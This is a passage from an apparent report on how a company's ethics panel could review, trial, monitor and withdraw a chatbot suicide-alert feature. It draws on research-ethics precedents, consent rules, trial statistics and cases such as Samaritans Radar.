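Publicity can also make safety measures less effective. If the company published the exact phrases that trigger an alert, some users would avoid them. It can instead publish the reasons for the alert and its error rates.

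### Would another panel decide differently?

Panels that judge one case at a time may answer the same question differently. In 1982 Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz reported sending three flawed research proposals to 22 review boards at major American universities. The boards applied ethical and scientific standards very inconsistently. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues described submitting a real observational study to the boards of 43 Veterans Affairs sites. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

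These results are embarrassing, but Green's boards disagreed much more about procedure than about whether the study could go ahead. Sarah Edwards, Richard Ashcroft and Simon Kirchin argued in 2004 that differences between committees aren't necessarily a fault, since careful people can weigh the same considerations differently. That argument is less reassuring to a user who gets an alert that another panel would have refused.

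A larger panel doesn't make decisions much more consistent in close cases. If each member has a 60% chance of approving a borderline measure, independently of the others, two panels of three will reach different decisions about 46% of the time. Two panels of nine will disagree about 39% of the time.

The panel's earlier decisions are a more useful guide. If it required an employee to read the conversation before an alert about suicide is sent, it should require the same for an alert about eating disorders or explain why that case is different. Daniels and Sabin compared a similar use of past decisions to case law, in which judges' past reasons constrain their later ones.

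The FDA is more cautious about precedent. It treats each request for expanded access as a unique clinical situation, so approval for one patient doesn't guarantee approval for the next. But its guidance gives reasons that can justify a different answer, such as another stage of the disease, a new safety signal, or a trial that the earlier patient couldn't join. A safety panel could similarly adopt a rule that it may depart from an earlier decision if it can name a relevant difference in the people, the evidence or the alternatives. It should also be free to admit that the earlier decision was a mistake, because otherwise a bad decision based on little evidence could guide it for years.

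### When cases should become a rule

Judging the same question afresh each time it comes up wastes time and can lead to inconsistent decisions. Drug regulators avoid this by moving patients from single requests into a group programme with fixed criteria. The FDA may ask for one when it expects several emergency requests for similar patients. In an interview for *Factors influencing pharmaceutical companies’ decisions to pursue compassionate use programs*, a company representative recalled that the Dutch regulator told the company to apply for a group programme after around eight or ten patients. *Compassionate use programs in Italy* (De Panfilis, Satolli and Costantini, 2018) describes an Italian ethics committee that noticed a high number of requests and examined one cancer patient's case in depth as a basis for recommendations on how doctors should apply.

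Eight or ten cases are enough to draft a rule but not to trust it completely. Even if the panel gave the same answer in all ten cases, up to 26% of future cases could deserve a different one, at a 95% confidence level. After 30 identical answers, the figure is still about 10%. These figures assume that future cases resemble past ones.

A standing rule makes sense once the panel has given the same answer for the same reasons several times, knows how at least some of those cases turned out, and can describe the exceptions clearly enough for an employee working at night to recognise them. An exception should be as specific as "Don't notify a contact whom the user has described as violent", because "Don't notify unsuitable contacts" leaves the employee to decide who is unsuitable. The rule should have an expiry date, and the panel should check a random sample of the decisions employees make under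 it.

CompAC has moved in this direction. MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan report in *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years* that Johnson & Johnson now reviews requests itself, with advice from the committee, and asks for help only with unusual or novel ones. The committee also reviews the company's criteria for each new drug. This is efficient, but a company that decides which cases are unusual can avoid referring awkward ones, which is another reason for a panel to sample the routine cases.

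### Does ethics consultation change outcomes?

A fair and consistent procedure may still make no difference to anyone's health. The best-known test is a randomised trial in intensive care at seven American hospitals, which Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published in 2003. It included 551 patients whose treatment had led to conflicts over values, such as whether to continue life support. The researchers offered an ethics consultation in a random half of the cases.

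Similar numbers of patients died in both groups. But among those who died in hospital, patients in the consultation group had spent about three fewer days there, including 1.4 fewer in intensive care, and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Of the staff, patients and relatives who gave their opinion, 87% found the consultations helpful.

The main result covers only patients who died, and nobody could have identified them when the trial began. Because death rates were similar, the comparison is probably fair, but it is less secure than one of all 551 patients. The result is also a benefit only if the extra days of treatment did the patients no good. In a later trial at one hospital, published in 2014, William Andereck and colleagues sent ethicists to long-stay intensive care patients without waiting for a conflict, and found no clear reduction in time spent in intensive care. Consultation may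 therefore help mainly when people already disagree.

Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewing software safeguards this way prevents injuries. A company with dozens of small proposals a year could get some evidence by sending a random half of them to the panel and counting how many in each half the company later has to withdraw or repair. It shouldn't randomize measures as risky as the contact alert.

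### What the written record should contain

A record has to show why the panel thought the decision was acceptable to the people it affects. An ethics assurance case does this by extending the safety case to cover fairness and autonomy. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) presents one for Dora, an AI system that phones patients after cataract surgery and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Its top claim is that using Dora is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably object. This is supported by the claim that benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed, with a table for each that covers every group.

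When the team considered each group in turn, it found unexpected risks to frontline clinicians, particularly to their autonomy. But several team members work for Dora's maker, and the team had not yet held workshops with a wider range of affected people. Its view of what others could reasonably object to was therefore partly a guess.

The test of reasonable objection is still useful for the contact alert. A crime novelist who gets a false alarm will be annoyed, but he probably can't reasonably object to the alert existing if he chose it and can switch it off. A woman who can't remove a violent ex-husband as her contact certainly has a reasonable objection.

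The record should also show whether the people deciding understood what they approved. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a polished safety case, perhaps written with AI, can persuade a decision-maker who hasn't understood it. They propose a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which the decision-maker claims to understand the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. She supports the claim by, for example, explaining the argument in her own words and predicting what would happen if a piece of evidence turned out to be weak. Where she relies on somebody else's understanding, she says why she trusts it.

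The most useful part is the chair's list of what she doesn't understand, with a note on whether the decision depends on each item. The chair of the contact-alert panel may not know how the classifier calculates its scores, which hardly matters if she knows how often it is wrong, but it matters a great deal if she doesn't know how contacts react. At the end, she rates her understanding as sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

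Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The team found so many problems that it changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in better controls and evidence. Writing the statements also made team members admit gaps in their own understanding. However, the team designed tests of understanding but didn't take them, so there is no evidence yet that the statements lead to better decisions. The full method would be excessive for most safety measures, but the list of gaps takes perhaps half an hour and seems worth including every time.

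Here is a one-page record for the contact alert, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Contact alert, version 3. Adults may choose one contact. An employee reads each flagged conversation before any notice goes out. |
| Facts agreed | The classifier mostly matches clinicians' labels. We have no data on what contacts do. |
| Facts disputed | How many users will stop confiding in the chatbot. Whether contacts will see the notice in time. |
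| Options | Hotline number alone; message encouraging the user to write to the contact; alert in a trial; alert for everyone |
| Views before discussion | Trial 5, postpone 2, message 1, everyone 1 |
| Decision | Deploy while testing. A random half of consenting users get the alert. Everyone sees the hotline number. |
| Vote | 7 to 2 |
| Reasons | The alert may save lives, but its benefit depends on how contacts respond, and only a trial can show that. |
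| Dissent | Privacy lawyer: "Try the message first. It doesn't require a stranger to read anything." Psychiatrist: "We should wait until we have a safer way to ask about violent partners." |
| Reasonable objections | A user may fear her contact. She can remove the contact at any time, and employees won't notify anyone she has described as violent. |
| Not understood | How the classifier calculates its scores (the decision doesn't depend on this). How contacts react (it does, so the trial must measure this). |
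| Understanding | Sufficient for a trial, insufficient for general release |
| Scope | Friends and relatives only. Approval lapses after 12 months or when the classifier changes. |
| Earlier decisions | None on alerts to outsiders |
| Appeal | Anyone affected may write to the chair. Three people who didn't vote will answer within ten working days. |
| Attached | Monitoring plan and stopping rules |
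| Signed | Panel chair; executive responsible for the release |

The chair should write the record before the meeting ends and read it aloud, because members often discover then that they agreed to different things. If the company later departs from the decision, the executive who signed should add the reasons to the same page. Janssen similarly promised to explain any departure to CompAC. The public version can leave out members' names and anything that would help someone evade the classifier, but it should keep the dissents.

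## Setting conditions, measuring the effect and stopping

If the panel votes to deploy the contact alert while testing it but sets no conditions, the product team can decide how many people get the alert, what counts as success, and whether the test ever ends. In 2014 a British charity released a suicide alert without most of these conditions and suspended it nine days later.

### Samaritans Radar

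Samaritans, which runs a crisis line, launched Radar, a free application for Twitter (now X), on October 29, 2014. Anyone could sign up to monitor the accounts they followed. When a post contained certain phrases, such as "help me" or "hate myself", Radar emailed the person who had signed up, with a link to the post and advice on offering support. Samaritans explains that Radar was meant to give people a second chance to see a worrying post from a friend. The charity also relied on a 2013 study that found an association between suicide rates and the rate of tweets from users who seemed to be at risk, but that association doesn't show that emailing a follower helps anybody.

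Samaritans neither told the people whose posts Radar scanned nor asked for their consent. They could opt out by sending the charity a direct message, according to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*, but someone who had never heard of Radar wouldn't have known to do this. Critics objected that people would censor their posts in a place where they had found support, and that a bully could sign up to learn when a victim was at their lowest. The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll* reported that more than 1,200 people had signed a petition against the app. Samaritans suspended it on November 7, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015. It also deleted all the data.

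The charity deserves credit for stopping quickly. But a pilot with a few hundred pairs of friends who had both agreed to take part would probably have brought out the same objections while affecting far fewer people. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* reports that even Samaritans wasn't sure who the "data controller" was, the party legally responsible for the personal data. The charity doesn't describe any plan to measure results, so nobody knows whether Radar led to helpful phone calls or whether it silenced people who then got worse.

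### Conditions a panel can attach

The contact alert avoids Radar's worst flaw, because users choose their own contact. It still needs limits, and the panel could write them like this:

| Condition | Example for the contact alert |
|---|---|
| Limited group | Adults who have been through a suicidal crisis, volunteer for the trial, and say privately that they feel safe with their contact |
| Staged rollout | 300 users until 100 notices have gone out, then 3,000 users, then the full trial, with the panel's agreement before each step |
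| End date | Approval lapses after 12 months |
| Named owner | One executive, with a deputy for nights and weekends, who can switch the alert off without asking anyone |
| Stopping rule | New notices stop if more than five of the first 100 users whose contacts get a notice say that it left them worse off |

Software companies already use staged rollouts to catch crashes, and often move from 1% of users to everyone within days. That is too fast for a safety measure, because crashes show up within minutes but it may take months to notice that users have stopped confiding in the chatbot.

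The size of each stage should depend on how many notices the company expects to send. If employees check every flag, the figures from the break-even calculation imply that about 0.21% of ordinary users would trigger a notice in a given week. A pilot with 300 of them would take three years to produce 100 notices. If all 300 had been through a crisis before and 5% were at risk each week, the same pilot would need about nine weeks. But the company would then be starting with the people whom a bad notice could hurt most, so the first stage needs the closest supervision.

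A stage without serious harm is only partly reassuring. If something hasn't happened in n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at a 95% confidence level. After 100 notices without a violent reaction, the true rate could still be about 3%. To rule out a 2% rate of violence or tighter control, the company would need about 150 notices in a row without either. It would have to ask the users about reactions, because few contacts will report their own.

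If a pilot has an end date, whoever wants to continue it has to argue for doing so. Without one, it can run for years because nobody has a reason to schedule a meeting to end it. The record should name the owner, because a team can easily assume that someone else is watching the numbers. The owner also needs the technical means to stop the alert at night.

### What users must be told and may refuse

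*Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) proposes three protections borrowed from medical research: informed consent, access to existing safeguards during the test, and reporting of harm. These protections would cover any "safety-critical" technology, which the paper defines as technology whose use poses significant risks to people's physical or mental well-being. A contact alert meets this definition, even though its purpose is safety.

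Millar and Heppner think that, to get consent, companies must at a minimum tell people that they are in an experiment, what it is for and what risks the companies can foresee, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out. They don't think a typical licence agreement is enough. In the contact-alert trial, the sign-up screen should explain that nobody knows whether the alert helps, that chance determines who gets it, that an employee may read flagged conversations, and that a notice could lead to a difficult talk with the contact. Someone who refuses or leaves later should keep access to the chatbot and the hotline number. The contact also needs an explanation and the right to refuse.

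The argument for keeping existing safeguards is based on a 2018 crash in which a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking system, which it said was to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". A safety researcher thought the system might have prevented the death. No company can ask every pedestrian for consent, so existing safeguards matter more than consent for protecting bystanders.

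In the contact-alert trial, both groups should therefore keep all the help the chatbot already offers, not only the hotline number that some states require. It is less clear what the principle requires when the existing safeguard is unproven, like the reminder that a chatbot isn't human. Millar and Heppner are referring to validated safety features, so where the law allows it, withholding the reminder from some users in a trial seems compatible with their view.

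Companies rarely ask for consent to ordinary product tests. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people in social media tests rarely know they are being tested. It describes the risk as usually minimal, but recommends asking for consent when the topic is sensitive, or explaining the test afterwards if telling people in advance would spoil it.

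American research rules also allow some studies without consent. Under 45 CFR 46.116(f), a review board can waive it if all of these conditions hold:

1. The study poses no more than minimal risk.
2. Researchers couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver.
3. If the study uses identifiable private information, researchers couldn't practicably use an anonymous version.
4. The waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare.
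5. Where appropriate, participants get an explanation afterwards.

Convenience isn't enough to meet the second condition. But if a measure will eventually apply to everyone, a trial limited to volunteers may give misleading results, because volunteers differ from other people. Vogt, Heck and colleagues say in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* that review boards customarily waive consent when requiring it would make a low-risk trial uninformative in this way.

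A comparison of two kind wordings of a legally required reminder could probably get a waiver. The contact alert couldn't, because telling another person something very private is more than a minimal risk, and the company has to ask users to choose a contact anyway.

A company can also assign users at random first and then ask for consent only from those offered the new measure. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* reports a survey in which the public largely found this acceptable, but the survey described a trial of a common food supplement, and people may feel differently about a suicide alert. The method also weakens the comparison, since users who decline the measure still count in the group that was offered it. It is better to recruit users who want the alert and then choose at random who gets it now and who gets it after the trial, if it works.

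### Minors and people in crisis

American rules normally require a parent's permission for research on children, and also the child's own agreement if the child is old enough. A review board can waive the parent's permission when requiring it wouldn't protect the child, for example when the parents are abusive, but another safeguard must then replace it.

These rules fit the contact alert reasonably well. A 15-year-old whose father hits her shouldn't need his signature to name her aunt as a contact. The panel should probably require minors to name an adult, because many teenagers would otherwise name a friend their own age, who may not know how to respond to an alert.

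Starting with adults avoids most of these problems, but the company learns nothing about teenagers. If the trial goes well, the company will be tempted to extend the alert to teenagers based on the results from adults. The panel can prevent this by limiting its approval to adults and setting a date to discuss a separate study of teenagers.

People with suicidal thoughts can often make sound decisions about research, and excluding them would remove the people the trial is about. But nobody should have to read a consent form during a crisis, so the company should ask for consent at sign-up, when the user is calm, and explain then whether she can cancel a notice later. It can ask again every few months. If a user is in danger, the chatbot should offer help and wait until later to mention the study.

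American rules allow emergency research without consent on patients who can't give it in time, such as people in cardiac arrest. That exception doesn't fit here, because the company can ask its users months in advance.

Even measuring the results creates a duty. If the company sends a monthly questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, someone will eventually answer that they plan to kill themselves that night. An employee has to read such answers from both groups the same day.

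### Three designs and what each can miss

In a randomised release, chance decides which users get the measure. With enough users, the two groups will be similar in other respects, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the measure. The statistician should compare everyone assigned to the alert with everyone assigned to go without it. Users who switched the alert off should still be counted in the alert group, because they are likely to differ from those who kept it on.

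A randomised release can still miss important effects. Users without the alert may read about it in the news and stop confiding in the chatbot too, which would hide the harm. Users upset by a notice may be the ones who ignore the final survey. A trial also can't show whether contacts would begin to ignore such notices if they became common, and it may end too soon to detect slower effects. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* points out that many medical questions need much longer follow-up than technology companies usually allow, although automatic data collection can make this easier.

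In a stepped release, a company introduces the measure in one region after another, in random order, and compares the regions that have it with those still waiting. Facebook could have released its suicide detection this way. The method suits a company that can't launch everywhere at once, perhaps because it has too few trained employees to read flagged conversations.

The main difficulty is that later periods contain more users with the alert, so anything else that changes over time gets mixed up with its effect, and the statistician has to separate the two. People in the same region also resemble one another, which makes each additional user less informative. In a simple comparison of regions, the number of users must be larger by a factor of

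1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of users per region and r measures how alike they are. With 2,000 users per region and an r of just 0.001, the trial needs three times as many people. A stepped release needs a different calculation, because each region also serves as its own comparison, but the similarity still matters. And once every region has the alert, there is nobody left to compare with, so harms that develop slowly can go unnoticed.

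A before-and-after comparison is the easiest design to run, but also the weakest. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* reports that most research on improving healthcare services uses such comparisons or a stronger version with many measurements over time. If fewer users mention suicide after the launch, the alert may have helped, but the company may also have updated its model that week, or a celebrity's death may have raised the earlier figure. Users whom the classifier flags at their worst moment will also, on average, be somewhat better a month later even without the alert.

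Such data can be hard to interpret. In 2003 and 2004, for example, the FDA warned that antidepressants could increase suicidal thoughts in young people. Christine Lu and colleagues reported in 2014 that antidepressant use among adolescents then fell by about 31%, relative to the earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22%. Deaths by suicide didn't change. The warnings may have kept young people from treatment they needed. But critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, and because the FDA had warned the whole country at once, there was no unwarned group for comparison.

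A before-and-after comparison is acceptable if the expected effect is large and immediate and nothing else changes. Adding a comparison group, as in the survey of Washington and another state, makes it much stronger.

### How many users a trial needs

A trial needs enough people to tell a real effect from luck. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding one that exists (the power). If p₁ is the share of users harmed without the measure and p₂ the share harmed with it, the number of users in each group is about

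n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 2% to 1.6%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0353 ÷ 0.000016, or about 17,300. The other rows use the same formula, with invented rates:

| Outcome | Without the alert | With the alert | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency treatment for self-harm within six months, among people with an earlier crisis | 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 |
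| The same outcome, if only half of the alert group accepts the alert | 2% | 1.8% | 73,000 |
| Death by suicide within a year, among users in general | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 3.5 million |
| A friend or relative gets in touch within a day of a crisis | 30% | 40% | 350 |

The alert prevents a fifth of the harm in both the first row and the third, but the third needs about 200 times as many users because deaths are rare. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of users needed, so it helps to recruit only people who want the alert.

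The last row shows why surrogate outcomes tempt companies. With 350 users per group, all of whom have had a crisis, a company could finish the trial within months and truthfully announce that the alert "works". But this would show only that more relatives call, and some of those calls may end in a quarrel. A sensible compromise is to use the surrogate to decide whether to expand the trial, while keeping emergency treatment as the main outcome. The company would still need surveys or, with permission, medical records to track that treatment.

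The company should name the smallest effect it wants to detect before a trial starts. *Power Analysis is Essential* (2025) tested whether rounded buttons get more clicks than square ones, after announcing publicly that it was looking for a relative change of 2%. The study it repeated had claimed a 55% effect from 919 visits. A panel should be suspicious when a tiny trial finds a huge benefit, because small trials produce impressive results by luck more often than people expect.

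### Equipoise and the dislike of experiments

Giving the alert to only half of the volunteers is fair if there is equipoise among informed experts, meaning that they are divided as a group for good reasons, even if each has an opinion. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued for this version of equipoise in 1987, because doctors could hardly ever take part in a trial if they had to be perfectly undecided.

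A panel can measure equipoise instead of assuming it. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* surveyed 75 clinicians in Pakistan about a talking therapy for young people who harm themselves. It asked whether each clinician preferred the therapy plus usual care or usual care alone, to see whether the group was uncertain even if individual clinicians had preferences. The contact-alert company could ask psychologists and people who have been suicidal a similar question. If 95% of them wanted the alert and had good reasons, withholding it would be hard to defend. Equipoise can also end during a trial, once the results have convinced most reasonable doubters.

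Many people dislike trials even when equipoise holds. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, a hospital director wanted to reduce deadly catheter infections by reminding doctors of a list of standard precautions. Some participants read that he printed the list on every doctor's badge, others that he hung it up as a poster, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to see which saved more lives. On a 1-to-5 scale of appropriateness, participants rated the badge 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

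Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the other situations they tried, and healthcare workers reacted much like everyone else. The researchers also sorted participants' comments in four experiments. Of the participants who had read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy for everyone made this complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either.

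Meyer and colleagues also describe a real case that resembles a safety measure. The education company Pearson gave some schools software with encouraging messages and others the same software without them. People were angry when they found out. But students who didn't see the messages attempted more problems, so without the test Pearson might well have given everyone the worse version.

Some researchers dispute that people dislike experiments as such. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, imagine a test of two desserts, one with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert alone upsets 30%, but the test upsets 60%, even though no one objects to testing itself. They argue that the experiment should be compared with the option each person likes least. Each participant in the 2019 studies they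 re-analysed had rated only one option, so they used new data from 99 people to help estimate the missing ratings. Across the seven situations they re-analysed, the experiment then scored 3.48 on average and the least-liked option 3.44. They also thought the hospital story was unfair, because the director seemed to withhold a reminder that could save lives only in the experiment.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, responded by having 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. On average, participants rated the experiment below their own least-liked policy in four of five situations, the exception being a test of self-driving car designs. Of all participants, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. Opinion was more divided than the averages suggest, with 44% ranking the experiment last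 and 37% ranking it first.

Later results are mixed too. Vogt and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people in 2020 and 2021. Depending on the situation, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below the option they liked least. The dislike was weakest for trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody could believe experts already knew the answer. Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis concluded in 2023 that the aversion "is neither generalizable nor robust" (their work is described in Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*). Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that this conclusion went far beyond the data, because long descriptions might have made participants inattentive.

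People's choices may matter more than their stated approval. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about two ways of getting poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% of one group thought an experiment was the most moral option. But in another group, whose members had a real chance of deciding what happened to 200 households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of a small sample of policy experts. Some of this support may come from the set-up, because participants could later earn money by predicting the results, which made information valuable to them. They were also choosing for other people.

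The evidence suggests that a company should expect complaints from a sizeable minority, but not widespread opposition. Hiding the trial would be a poor response, because secrecy would make a later scandal worse. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking for their help in finding out. This is honest, but in the experiment behind *Study design factors influencing patients’ willingness to participate in clinical research*, patients were less willing to join a trial when the description expressed this uncertainty. The company should still admit the uncertainty and plan for slower recruitment.

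### The monitoring board and its stopping rules

Someone other than the team that built the alert has to look at the results while the trial is running. In medicine, this is the job of a data and safety monitoring board, a small independent group that usually includes clinicians and a statistician. Before the trial starts, the board agrees with the researchers on how often it will meet and what would make it recommend stopping. It then sees the results for each trial group, which the company doesn't, and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. For the contact alert, three to five people could do this, and one should have personal experience of a suicidal crisis.

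In the spring of 1989, the board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial saw that 56 of 730 patients on two of the trial's heart drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on the placebo, and recommended stopping both drugs. A company that trusted its alert as much as doctors had trusted these drugs, and had nobody monitoring the results, might have dismissed such figures.

Stopping rules also protect against false hope. Product teams often have a dashboard that updates every day, and they may be tempted to stop on a good day. If a measure does nothing and a team tests for an effect ten times at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 19%. A simple remedy is to stop early for benefit only if the p-value is below 0.001, and to keep the usual 5% for the end. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the measure did nothing.)

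Stopping the notices for harm should require less proof. For example, the notices could stop if more than five of the first 100 affected users say that the notice left them worse off. If the true rate is 2%, which the panel might accept, this rule will stop the notices by mistake about 1.5% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, it will stop them about 94% of the time. The panel can adjust the threshold until it finds both probabilities acceptable. Some events, such as an assault by a contact after a notice, should lead to a pause the first time they happen.

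The board can't assume it will hear about every harm. When a user dies, the company may see only that the account has gone quiet, as it would if the user had got bored. The trial should therefore ask participants at the start for permission to check on them in other ways, and give contacts a number to call. Millar and Heppner suggest that an industry could agree on levels of harm at which any test must stop. They don't propose specific levels, and nobody seems to have agreed on any for suicide alerts.

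The board can also stop a trial if it sees halfway through that the alert has almost no chance of showing a benefit, because continuing would only expose more people to the alert's burdens.

### The harm of withdrawing a measure

Stopping a measure can also harm people who have come to rely on it. A brother who has agreed to be his sister's contact for alerts may check on her less often because he trusts the company to tell him if something is wrong. She may have given up another arrangement, such as a weekly call with a friend. If the company then switches the alert off without telling him, he will take its silence as good news, and she may be worse off than if the alert had never existed.

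The withdrawal plan should therefore exist before the launch. If the alert is dangerous, the company should stop the notices at once and tell users and contacts the same day. If the alert is merely useless, or its approval is about to lapse, a month's warning gives people time to arrange something else. The end date in the approval should start this process, not cause software to turn the alert off automatically. In both cases, the message should state plainly that contacts will no longer hear from the company, and it could help the user write to her contact herself.

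Some users will want to keep an alert that failed on average. It may help them, since a measure with no average effect can help some people and hurt others. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, sponsors should arrange before a trial to keep providing the treatment to participants who still need it, if the trial finds it beneficial and reasonably safe. That duty doesn't cover a failed alert, but the panel could let these users keep it for a few months if the board has seen no sign of harm.

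When a company has released a measure to everyone without testing it, withdrawing it may be the last chance to learn whether it worked. If there is no urgent danger, the company can first remove the measure from randomly chosen regions and compare them with the rest. This is a new trial, so it needs the research committee's approval and its own stopping rule in case the regions without the measure do worse.
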